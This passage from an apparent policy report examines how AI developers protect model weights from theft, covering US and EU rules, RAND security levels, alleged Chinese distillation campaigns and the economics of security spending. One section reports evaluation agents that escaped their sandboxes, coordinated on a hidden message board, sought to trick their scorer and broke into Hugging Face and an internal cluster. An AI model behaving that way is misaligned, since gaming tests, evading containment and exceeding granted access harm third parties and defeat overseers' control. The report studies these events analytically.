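| Commerce Department and Navy blocks on DeepSeek | Binding on government devices | A Chinese supplier | Yes, for the government's own devices |
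| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 | Voluntary, as a way to comply with binding law | Outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and other attackers a developer expects | Only if the developer expects them |

The executive order President Trump signed on 2 June set up a pre-release review in which the NSA and other agencies measure a model's hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to select those partners. An earlier draft had a 90-day period, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence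 Innovation and Security* (2026), rules out using this process to create compulsory licences.

Most of the order is about using AI to defend other systems. It directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, and agencies to give rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities better access to security tools. It provides no new money, but officials must look for existing grants that could support AI tools for finding flaws.

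The order makes the government responsible for security, requiring it to protect any model that a developer hands over. Officials would settle the safeguards for model weights later, according to a legal analysis, Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026). In August an official said the framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House still hadn't published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so outsiders could not tell how well the government had promised to guard the models.

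"Voluntary" may also be too mild a word. Mondaq's analysis suggests that developers who refuse could face national-security scrutiny and damage to their reputations. RUSI adds that developers have a commercial reason to cooperate because they want government contracts. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed a mandatory restriction. Its letter barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company cut off all its customers while it worked out how to comply. The government acted partly out of fear of foreign adversaries, but the immediate effect on Anthropic was lost business rather than a purchase of security.

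Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects the wording of the White House Accord to incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had got out of their test environments. The six signatories agreed to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor to check them again and a board committee to oversee the results. Trump called the deal "morally binding", but according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it carries no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge and leaves open who the auditors will be.

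CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that each company has since agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees will also aim to meet by the January date. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says a federal task force has 120 days from early October to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due at about the same time. These deadlines should produce sales of assurance within weeks. The signatories did not promise to keep spies out, but an auditor who checks whether a model can escape may also examine controls that would slow a spy, because the defences overlap.

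Governments can go further when they spend their own money, because a buyer can refuse a supplier. The Pentagon's label bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology. According to RUSI, the label followed a dispute over the use of the company's models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Anthropic sued to overturn it. A contractor could comply by switching to another developer whose weights were no better protected.

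The measures against Chinese models are more clearly about security. Beyond the blocks on DeepSeek, the No Adversarial AI Act would bar federal agencies from using models tied to foreign adversaries, according to R&D World. Another bill would stop agencies from buying software that relies on Chinese models with downloadable weights, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. TrojAI's results help explain why lawmakers might prefer a ban to a test. If nobody can reliably find a backdoor in a large language model, its country of origin is one of the few clues a buyer has. But a ban is crude because an attacker can also tamper with an American model, and it creates demand for other models rather than for protection.

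The EU's code of practice comes closest to a general duty to protect models from theft. Developers of the most capable models can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign its safety and security chapter agree to protect their models against theft and unauthorised access, and to state which attackers their defences should stop. These must include insiders, as well as outsiders who don't work for a state, and the goal must take account of how capable the model is. A developer is excused if anybody can already download a more capable model, because stealing the weaker one would add little danger. The code leaves developers to judge whether they should also defend against states. A company that names only criminals and insiders would plan for something like SL3 on RAND's scale, far short of the SL5 Standard.

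European officials can demand more, since the AI Office can require documents and evaluate models itself. RUSI contrasts these published legal powers with the secret American threshold. It also notes that the code does not define the "appropriate access" developers are asked to give outside evaluators, and that developers are reluctant to be open with the AI Office because it is a regulator.

### RAND's four approaches

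A government that wanted AI developers to withstand state attackers would have to choose how to get them to do it. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American systems of security rules, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed people from government, AI companies and the security industry. They developed three possible systems of rules for AI from the seven cases and added a fourth approach that relies on cooperation. Gifts to RAND, including from Open Philanthropy, paid for the work.

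| Approach | Who must take part | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | Every developer of high-risk general-purpose models | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want to sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by industry | Developers that volunteer | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
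| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low | Low |

Under the first approach, Congress would create an institute in the Commerce Department to enforce the standards. A developer would register its model, receive a risk tier, and submit a security plan for approval. Inspectors would visit, and government hackers would attack its systems. A developer that failed could face growing penalties or an order to suspend operations. This is the only one of the three systems that explicitly requires protection against states.

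The second approach would extend the programme through which the US government already approves cloud services. Outside assessors would check each developer against a low, medium or high standard, depending on how sensitive the government's data was. If the standard were too strict, developers could decide that federal business wasn't worth the trouble. The third approach would have outside auditors check each developer that volunteered. An industry committee would review the results, list the certified developers publicly and remove those that fell short. Developers would probably write weaker rules for themselves, though they might also write more practical ones and follow them more willingly. The fourth would offer developers services such as shared intelligence, simulated attacks by government hackers and help with vetting staff, but require nothing.

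These ratings are the researchers' judgements and don't include cost estimates. They may understate how much the government can achieve without a law. All six companies signed the Accord, and Mondaq's analysis suggests that few developers would refuse an invitation from the NSA. But rules are harder to carry out than to agree to, and Mitch and colleagues found that they work less well when any of four parts is weak: a capable body in charge, clear requirements, checks, and penalties. The Accord has checks, but its requirements are loose and it has no body in charge or penalties.

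The first approach could ease Nevo's worry that a developer that spends heavily on security falls behind its rivals. If every developer of high-risk models in the country had to meet the same standard, none would lose ground to another American company, although all might lose ground to foreign ones. Mitch and colleagues think such strict rules make sense if frontier AI could eventually cause catastrophic harm, and that the cheaper approaches make more sense if the danger is less severe.

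Enforcement would also depend on budgets that Congress has kept small. An institute with CAISI's 2026 appropriation could not inspect data centres, read security plans and run simulated attacks on several developers at once. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026 has a similar problem. It would require developers to submit powerful models to the NSA, which would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for capabilities that could help with cyber, chemical, biological or radiological attacks. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

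## Who attacks AI developers and how well they are protected

Few government rules require AI developers to keep out foreign spies, so how well developers protect themselves depends largely on which attackers they expect. Few attacks on them are publicly known, and the attackers include an employee, a lone hacker, rival companies and a large group of AI agents. Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading model's weights from a developer that keeps them private.

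| Target and date | Attacker | What the attacker got | Role of a foreign state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022 to 2023 | Linwei Ding, an employee | Files on the chips and software behind Google's AI | A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage |
| OpenAI, early 2023 | A hacker, in OpenAI's view a private individual | Staff discussions about its technology | None known |
| American developers, since at least late 2024 | Six Chinese AI companies, according to US agencies | Millions of answers from the models | The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew |
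| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's own AI agents | Control of some servers and limited private data | None |

The closest public case to a theft of model weights happened in 2023, when someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online. Meta had been sharing them with approved researchers, so nobody had to break in.

The public record overrepresents attackers who leave traces. OpenAI told its staff about the 2023 hacker, but the public learned of the incident only in 2024. If one theft in ten became public, to take an invented figure, there would be a 73 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) that three thefts all stayed secret. The lack of known thefts is therefore weak evidence that no state has stolen a model.

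Ding's case is the clearest link between a thief and a state. The engineer copied confidential files to a personal account while setting up an AI company in China, and in January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. To prove economic espionage, US prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that the government asked for it. The files contained know-how rather than model weights, and Ding already had access to them as an employee.

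### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is the best-documented way of taking developers' work, and it requires no break-in. Answers that include the original model's step-by-step reasoning are especially useful because the new model can learn the method as well as the result, so developers often hide that reasoning.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said in February 2026 that others had distilled their models without permission, according to Lawfare. Anthropic blamed Chinese labs for 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google described one attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. In April, Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale"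 campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

The most detailed accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory published on 8 September by the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the agency that defends America's critical infrastructure. The agencies say that six companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, and that distillation is the core of how these companies develop AI.

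| Company | Period | American models it used, according to the agencies | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12 models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok families | Training R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | Models from the same four families, including Claude Fable 5 | Training Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5 | Improving Qwen's coding and customer service |
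| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, other Claude models and Gemini | Improving M2's reasoning and coding |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude models and GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | Improving Step 4's coding and agent functions |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | Developing step-by-step reasoning |

American developers restrict access to their models in some regions, so the companies had to disguise where their requests came from. The agencies describe a grey market of "transfer stations", proxy services that pass requests on to American models. Other requests went through cloud providers and resellers that removed identifying details. The companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When a provider blocked one route, their software switched to another. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale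 Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, which suggests that it already had the switching system ready.

A campaign like this takes organisation, but it doesn't need a state's budget. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic counted produced 2,000 tokens, and that the companies paid $15 for a million tokens:

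16 million × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens

32,000 million tokens × $15 per million = $480,000

That is under half of the $1 million RAND assumes a crime syndicate or industrial spies, the attackers SL3 should stop, could spend on an operation. Staff and computing for training would cost extra, but a company building its own model has to pay for those anyway.

### How strong the accusation is

The agencies say that DeepSeek used 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and that R1 came out in early 2025. But their list includes OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek may have used these two for later versions of V3, or the agencies may have merged two lists. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away, so Moonshot could have run that model on its own computers.

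These slips are a reason to doubt the details about which American model trained which Chinese one, but they don't undermine the main claim, because three developers had reported large-scale distillation months earlier.

The agencies accuse the companies without hedging. Providers could check for signs such as groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, and thousands to millions of queries on a single topic. The agencies are more cautious about the Chinese state, saying that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that they present no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated the campaigns.

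None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, the Associated Press reported in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry also argued that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

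The ministry is right about the technique. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that academics commonly distil the big companies' models, and that people largely accept this as long as the academics aren't building commercial competitors. The American complaint is therefore about fraudulent accounts, broken terms of use and competition. The Institute for Law & AI questions the common assumption that distillation is theft. A developer whose model is distilled by a rival may lose some of its lead but keeps control of the model, unlike one whose weights are stolen.

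The agencies want developers to look for unusual usage, share information about suspects and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altering answers could harm many honest customers, who wouldn't know that they were getting a worse service. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 of a developer's million accounts belong to distillers, and that its detector catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else:

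correctly flagged: 1,000 × 0.9 = 900

wrongly flagged: 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

About eleven of every twelve flagged accounts would belong to innocent users. To avoid this, a developer would have to pay people to review the cases or buy a much better detector.

### Whether a company can be a state-level actor

A state-level actor is a government agency, or a group working for one, with more resources and patience than criminals have. The six companies don't meet this definition on the published evidence. They are businesses that wanted better models for less money, and the agencies say only that the companies' government probably knew what they were doing.

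Even if the companies serve China's interests by helping its AI catch up, as its government wants, that alone does not make them state-level actors. Almost any successful company benefits its home government, so a test based on benefit would include most large exporters. The Ding verdict gives such a test some support, since American law treats theft for the benefit of a foreign government as espionage. Evidence that officials had commissioned the distillation would settle the matter, because the companies would then resemble i-Soon, the Chinese company accused of selling its government access to email accounts.

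Whether a company distills a model for itself or on a state's orders matters more to governments than to developers. A government might sanction a company that acted for itself, but confront the state if the company acted on orders. The developer has to stop the same fraudulent accounts either way. Isolating its weights wouldn't help, because a distiller uses the service that the developer sells to everyone.

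States may still affect how much distillation there is. US-led restrictions bar China from some of the world's most advanced technology, according to the Associated Press. A company that can't buy enough of the best chips to train a leading model from scratch has more reason to copy one. US rules may therefore increase the distillation that US agencies are asking developers to pay to prevent.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

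In July 2026 OpenAI's defences failed against its own models. The company was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to test how well several of them could hack. In each task, an AI agent has to exploit a software flaw to get a secret text called a flag. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and wasn't supposed to reach the internet or communicate with the other agents. For the test, OpenAI had given the models weaker safeguards than its public products have.

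OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got around the isolation of their sandboxes. The sandboxes could fetch software packages from an internal server, where agents left notes for one another. The agents also found ways to make the server contact the internet for them. The first note dates from 12 May, during training. OpenAI rebuilt the server in early July after heavy agent activity had crashed it. The rebuild erased the notes, but an agent set up a new message board on 8 July.

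Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research then studied what the agents had done and why, in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The contractor, Greenblatt (2026), writes in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had found a way to work out the flags without solving the tasks. Some had read the published description of ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they had found each flag, so they began looking for ways to trick it.

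The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. One agent found Hugging Face login credentials left exposed online, and others used previously unknown software flaws to get further in. About 700 agents joined. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked. The agents gained control of several servers and took limited private data. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

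None of this improved their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how the agents had found the flags. The company partly blames tasks that offered no safe way to give up. Its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

An OpenAI team had noticed some message-board activity in late May, but the people who handled the July outage didn't understand its importance. The company's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, 68 days after the first note. By then Hugging Face had disclosed a break-in, without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

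The evidence about the agents' motives is better than the evidence about the damage. METR's team had about 1,300 transcripts and took no payment from OpenAI, but its agreement with the company excluded the extent of the break-in and the quality of the safeguards. Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI and its advisers, including CrowdStrike, for information on both. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they didn't catch it lying but weren't confident they would have noticed. Greenblatt's team estimated that this model accounted for about 5 per cent of the activity.

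The agents attacked without human direction, so they were neither criminals nor spies. But they adapted to the defences and tried to hide evidence of cheating, which distinguishes the attack from an ordinary accident. It was a failure of harm prevention if incidents are classified by human intent, and a failure of adversarial security if they are classified by whether an opponent adapts to the defence. Most of the controls that could have stopped it are the ones that stop intruders.

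RAND's scale gives a rough idea of the attack's size:

1,200 agents × 7 days = 8,400 agent-days, or about 23 agent-years

SL3 is meant to stop an attack by ten people working for several months, and SL4 an attack by 100 people working for a year. The agents' attack falls between the two. The comparison is crude because many agents worked for only part of the week and an agent's day isn't equivalent to a person's. Even so, a test that went wrong produced an attack on a scale that RAND had associated with large, organised groups of people.

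Companies other than OpenAI have also had this problem. Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's ratings

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed both companies at or slightly below SL3. It cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. The two outlets that summarised the report in detail, ProtoThema in *No one is safe* (2026) and the Israeli news site ynet, did not identify the assessors, so readers can't tell how strict they were. Rosen, the former White House official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper on the record that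 they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to The Free Press Journal.

Neither company disputed the rating in its published reply. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic said the industry needed to invest more in defending against state-backed attackers, and that protecting the most powerful models was a matter of national security that required cooperation with the government. According to ynet, an Anthropic spokesperson also said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and restricted the use of its development computers.

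Developers rated below SL3 have to worry about crime syndicates and insiders as well as foreign agencies. Ding, for example, took Google's files without needing a state's hacking tools.

Spies might want more from these companies than weights. The report came two days after the NSA warned that the companies' undisclosed mathematical discoveries threatened some encryption. Foreign agencies may already be storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, a practice called "harvest now, decrypt later". A description of a new way to break a code could fit in an email, so limiting how fast data can leave a building would hardly help. The developer would have to control who knew about the discovery.

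### Which attackers the companies plan for

In 2025, Anthropic's public safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set a security standard for models that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. The standard was meant to protect against attacks by activists, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state programmes that attack many targets with known methods. It did not cover attacks by sophisticated insiders, by state programmes that single out Anthropic, or by about ten other groups with similar abilities.

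Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its security measures were still not enough against sophisticated insiders or government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, according to The Free Press Journal. It added that no leading AI developer had reached the necessary level of security. This is consistent with the reported rating and makes it more believable, because a company has little reason to invent weaknesses in its own security.

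OpenAI has been less specific about human attackers. In 2025 it had made none of the concrete commitments that Nevo looked for, and it named no class of attacker in its reply to the Financial Times, as reported. It has been clearer about its own models. After the Hugging Face attack, it wrote that its safeguards must work as fast as the agents, and that it would slow the growth of the agents' abilities if the safeguards fell behind.

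Anthropic's 2025 list of attackers would have covered the hacker who read OpenAI's messages, and probably Ding, who used simple methods. The standard was about theft of weights, so the list didn't cover a rival that distils a model through ordinary accounts. All the attackers it listed were also people. Anyone using it to predict attacks over the following 18 months would have missed the two largest.

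### What made the companies spend

OpenAI's first well-documented increase in security came after DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. OpenAI said that DeepSeek had copied its models through distillation. It then sped up an overhaul of its security, according to Capacity Media's *OpenAI tightens security after DeepSeek copy claims*, which cites the Financial Times. OpenAI limited which employees could know about sensitive projects, kept important technology on offline computers, installed fingerprint scanners, required permission for outside internet connections and hired more security staff.

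Most of these measures, such as fingerprint scanners, do nothing to prevent distillation, because customers can still ask the chatbot questions. They do protect against spies and dishonest employees, which suggests that DeepSeek's success made OpenAI more worried about losing its secrets by any route. The visible threat to OpenAI was a rival company, but the measures would also hinder a state.

OpenAI next increased its security after the attack by its own agents. It isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible, delayed its main training runs, built more isolated sandboxes, restricted internet access and tightened control over weights in general. It also attributed the changes to the abilities of its next model, Astra. Rosen's list of what the companies need against China is much the same, and includes isolated systems and restricted staff access. Measures that a developer takes to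 contain its own software can therefore also help protect it from a foreign intelligence service.

Anthropic said its security work was a response to hostile states. This is the best evidence that fear of states causes spending on security, but it is mixed. Restricting development computers also helps contain AI agents, and Anthropic had reported escapes by its own agents. Describing security as a national problem also strengthens the case for government help, though Anthropic had admitted its weakness against states months before the newspaper asked.

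The cost of these measures is probably large compared with the public figures for AI security. If Anthropic moved 50 people (an invented number consistent with "dozens"), and each costs the $350,000 a year that IFP assumes for a technical employee at CAISI, their work costs $17.5 million a year, more than CAISI's appropriation for 2026. The delay could cost far more. If the next model would add $500 million a month to Anthropic's revenue, also an invented figure, a six-week delay would cost almost $700 million, about 40 times as much as the staff. Gartner's forecast would include neither the staff costs nor the lost revenue.

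Even without a threat from hostile states, OpenAI would probably have tightened its security after DeepSeek's release and again after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic might have delayed its training for less time, or not at all. Only the threat from hostile states would justify protection above SL3, and the assessments suggest that neither company has fully reached SL3.

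## Why spending falls short of need

A developer can have sound financial reasons not to pay for protection against a foreign intelligence service, even if it considers that service its most dangerous opponent. One reason is that much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. Stopping a state may also require one very large outlay, so that spending half as much buys almost no protection.

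### How much security a company should buy

Economists often start from a model by Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A company has a probability v of suffering a breach, and would lose L if it did. If it spends z on security, the probability falls to S(z). The company should choose the z that makes this sum as small as possible:

S(z)L + z

Here S(z)L is the loss the company should still expect after spending z. Gordon and Loeb assume that spending always lowers the probability of a breach, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The company should therefore stop spending when one more dollar would cut the expected loss by only a dollar.

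For two families of S(z), they proved that the best spending is always below 1/e, about 37 per cent, of vL, the loss the company would expect if it spent nothing. The number is easiest to understand when each extra million removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, so that S(z) = v·e^(−az) for some constant a. The best spending, as a share of the expected loss, is then:

z ÷ vL = ln(avL) ÷ avL

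The share of an expected loss worth spending on security is largest when avL equals e, about 2.72, where it reaches 1/e, or about 37%. The share is smaller when security measures work much better, because a small sum removes most of the risk, and when they work much worse, because they are poor value. A company that expects to lose $100 million should therefore spend at most about $37 million, and often far less.

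*Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) later showed that the limit holds much more widely. It applies whenever each equal increase in spending removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the one before. For example, if the first million halves the risk, the next million can at most halve what is left.

The Gordon-Loeb limit on security spending can fail when a known sum would remove the risk completely. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* gives examples that meet all the model's original assumptions, yet the best level of spending is close to 50 per cent of the expected loss. Relaxing one condition, on how smoothly the risk falls, raises the figure to nearly 100 per cent. In those cases the risk falls to zero in an almost straight line. Each dollar reduces the risk by nearly as much as the one before, so a company that has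 good reason to start spending should continue until the risk is almost gone.

Gordon and Loeb also treat the chance of an attack as fixed, but a spy can respond to the defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who, like the defender, weighs costs and benefits. The defender's best spending can then be as high as the whole potential loss, and it can jump between the maximum and nothing when the system's initial vulnerability changes slightly.

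Two of Gordon and Loeb's caveats matter for attacks by states. Their limit on spending assumes no large fixed costs, and a company should not buy a measure at all if its fixed cost is high enough. They also didn't intend the model for national assets or catastrophic losses. The model can still describe how a company weighs its own costs and benefits when defending against a state, but it cannot set the right level of protection for a country.

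"The Economics of Information Security Investment" shows that a company may be right to neglect its most exposed information. In one example, with a potential loss of $400,000, the company should spend nothing if the chance of a successful attack is below about 10 per cent or above about 70 per cent. Above 70 per cent, protection reduces the risk too little to justify its cost. RAND's experts gave the most capable states a better than 80 per cent chance of exploiting a flaw in a developer's machine-learning software. A developer that accepts this estimate could conclude that it should concentrate on defending against criminals rather than those states.

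### Two attackers, two answers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a 20 per cent chance of losing its model weights to criminals, and that spending z million dollars reduces this chance to:

S(z) = 0.2 ÷ (1 + z/50)

The first $50 million halves the risk. Finding the lowest total cost gives the best spending, in millions of dollars:

z = 50 × (√(0.2L ÷ 50) − 1)

The answer depends on whose losses L includes. A theft would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone together, including the developer, $20 billion.

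| $ million | Counting only the developer's loss | Counting everyone's losses |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a theft | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Expected loss with no spending | 200 | 4,000 |
| Best spending | 50 | 397 |
| Chance of theft after spending | 10% | 2.2% |
| Remaining expected loss plus spending | 150 | 844 |

The developer spends $50 million, a quarter of the loss it would expect if it spent nothing. This leaves a 10 per cent chance of theft, and the total cost to everyone, including the spending, is $2.05 billion a year. Spending $397 million would cut that total by about $1.2 billion, to its lowest possible level, but would raise the developer's own total cost from $150 million to $420 million.

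Now replace the criminals with a state that ordinary measures don't slow down. The chance of theft is still 20 per cent, and the only thing that helps is an isolated facility, which costs $2 billion and removes the risk completely. The gain from building it, in millions of dollars, is:

for everyone: 0.2 × 20,000 − 2,000 = 2,000

for the developer: 0.2 × 1,000 − 2,000 = −1,800

Society would gain $2 billion, but the developer would lose $1.8 billion. The developer would refuse even if it knew the state would succeed, because it would pay $2 billion to avoid a $1 billion loss. The two attackers do the same damage with the same probability, yet the criminals create $50 million of demand and the state creates none. Someone who judged the threats by the developer's purchases would think only criminals mattered.

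A government that wanted the facility would have to contribute at least $1.8 billion or make it compulsory. Proposals for public money, such as Nevo's, follow this reasoning.

The example assumes that nothing cheaper than the facility works against a state. If the gradual measures worked equally well against spies, spending $397 million on them would bring the total cost to society to $844 million, less than half the price of the facility. RAND's experts disagreed about how well such measures would work against states.

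### Protection that benefits other people

The White House Council of Economic Advisers wrote in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that externalities may cause "rational underinvestment" in cybersecurity. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) describes how the Gordon–Loeb model can include externalities by adding other people's losses to the company's own before calculating the best level of spending.

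When a company removes malware from its computers, the suppliers and customers in its network also become safer without paying for it. Lelarge found that spending in such a network is always below the level that would be best for everyone. In some cases, a company has less reason to protect itself as more of the others do so. AI developers face a similar problem with the secure chips that SL5 would need. Once one developer has paid a manufacturer to design them, its rivals can buy them too, so each has a reason to wait.

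Protection sometimes moves the harm to somebody else. A spy who wants any leading American model can steal one from a second developer if the first is too difficult to steal from. This gives each developer a reason to be better protected than its competitors, which should increase spending. But one company's spending may do little for the public until the others catch up.

Companies that only use AI leave out other people's losses too. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, extends the Gordon–Loeb model to a company that decides how widely to deploy AI as well as how much to spend on protecting it. The damage from a breach rises with the AI's abilities, because Choi assumes that companies give more capable systems access to more data and more authority to act. Choi's formula for profit implies this rule for the best security spending on each unit of AI deployed:

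√(damage factor) − 1

The damage factor measures how severe a breach would be. Suppose it is 16 when everyone's losses count, but 4 when only the company's do. The company should then spend 3 on each unit of AI to serve everyone's interests, but it will choose to spend 1.

Choi's central result is that better AI can lead a company to use less of it, because the extra risk outweighs the extra output. Companies with large potential losses and poor controls may therefore protect themselves from a threat by keeping AI away from sensitive work instead of buying security. Choi's result is mathematical and depends on the link between a system's ability and its access, so it no longer holds if the company can limit what a capable system is allowed to access.

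### Rivals that do not spend

When security delays releases and a rival can take advantage of the delay, a developer may decline to buy it even if it would pay for itself. Nevo calls this a race to the bottom. Suppose two developers each earn $1 billion a year. Strict security costs a developer $200 million a year and saves it $250 million in expected losses from theft. It also slows new releases, so if only one developer adopts it, $300 million of profit moves to the other.

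| Annual profit, $ million | B adopts strict security | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts strict security | A 1,050, B 1,050 | A 750, B 1,300 |
| A does not | A 1,300, B 750 | A 1,000, B 1,000 |

A and B each earn more without strict security, whatever the other does, so neither adopts it and each earns $1,000 million. Both would earn more if both adopted it. A rule requiring them to do so would therefore raise their profits, and they might even ask for one. This problem differs from externalities because the developers themselves lose.

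The strength of this effect depends on how much customers care about getting a new model a few weeks earlier. The $300 million figure is invented, and no public figure exists to replace it. Anthropic's reported delay in training its next model suggests that fear of rivals does not always prevent a delay.

### Buyers who cannot see what they are buying

Companies could still earn back the cost of security if customers paid more for it. But customers can't test how well a developer guards its weights the way they can test how well a model writes code.

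Suppose a bank would pay $100 a month per employee for a model from a well-protected developer and $60 for one from a careless developer. Good protection costs the developer $30 a month per employee. The bank can't tell the developers apart and thinks half of them are careless, so it offers everyone $80. The careful developer keeps $50 after paying for security, and the careless one keeps $80. Careful developers therefore have an incentive to cut back on security, and as they do, the bank lowers its offer towards $60. In the end nobody sells good protection, even though it is worth $40 to the bank and costs only $30. Economists call this a market for lemons, after George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars.

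Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) interviewed dozens of people in AI companies, investment firms, government and civil society for *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They expect governments and large companies to buy more cautiously and want more safety and security than consumers, who know less about the products and bear less of the risk. Developers also use their models internally, and if a developer keeps its most capable model for its own research, there is no customer to ask how well it is guarded.

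Outside testing could reveal quality, and some of the assessments that developers now pay for may do so. But the public knows how OpenAI and Anthropic score on RAND's scale mainly from a newspaper report based on unnamed sources.

Giving customers better information would improve the security of model weights less than other kinds of security. A bank that learns its AI assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection has a direct reason to change supplier. But if a foreign state copies the model's weights, the bank's assistant keeps working as before, so even a well-informed customer may see no reason to pay more to prevent the theft.

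### Why insurers separate out state attacks

Insurance can put a price on a risk that a company would otherwise ignore, but insurers have partly withdrawn from covering attacks by states. In August 2022, Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where groups of investors called syndicates write policies, required ordinary cyber policies to exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks that "significantly impair" a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. The rules took effect on 31 March 2023.

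Insurers had learned from the NotPetya attack of 2017 how expensive such attacks could be. The malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including the American drug maker Merck, which claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers. The American and British governments blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The insurers cited a clause in Merck's property policy that excluded warlike action, but a New Jersey court ruled that the clause didn't cover a cyberattack, according to Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026). The insurers eventually settled.

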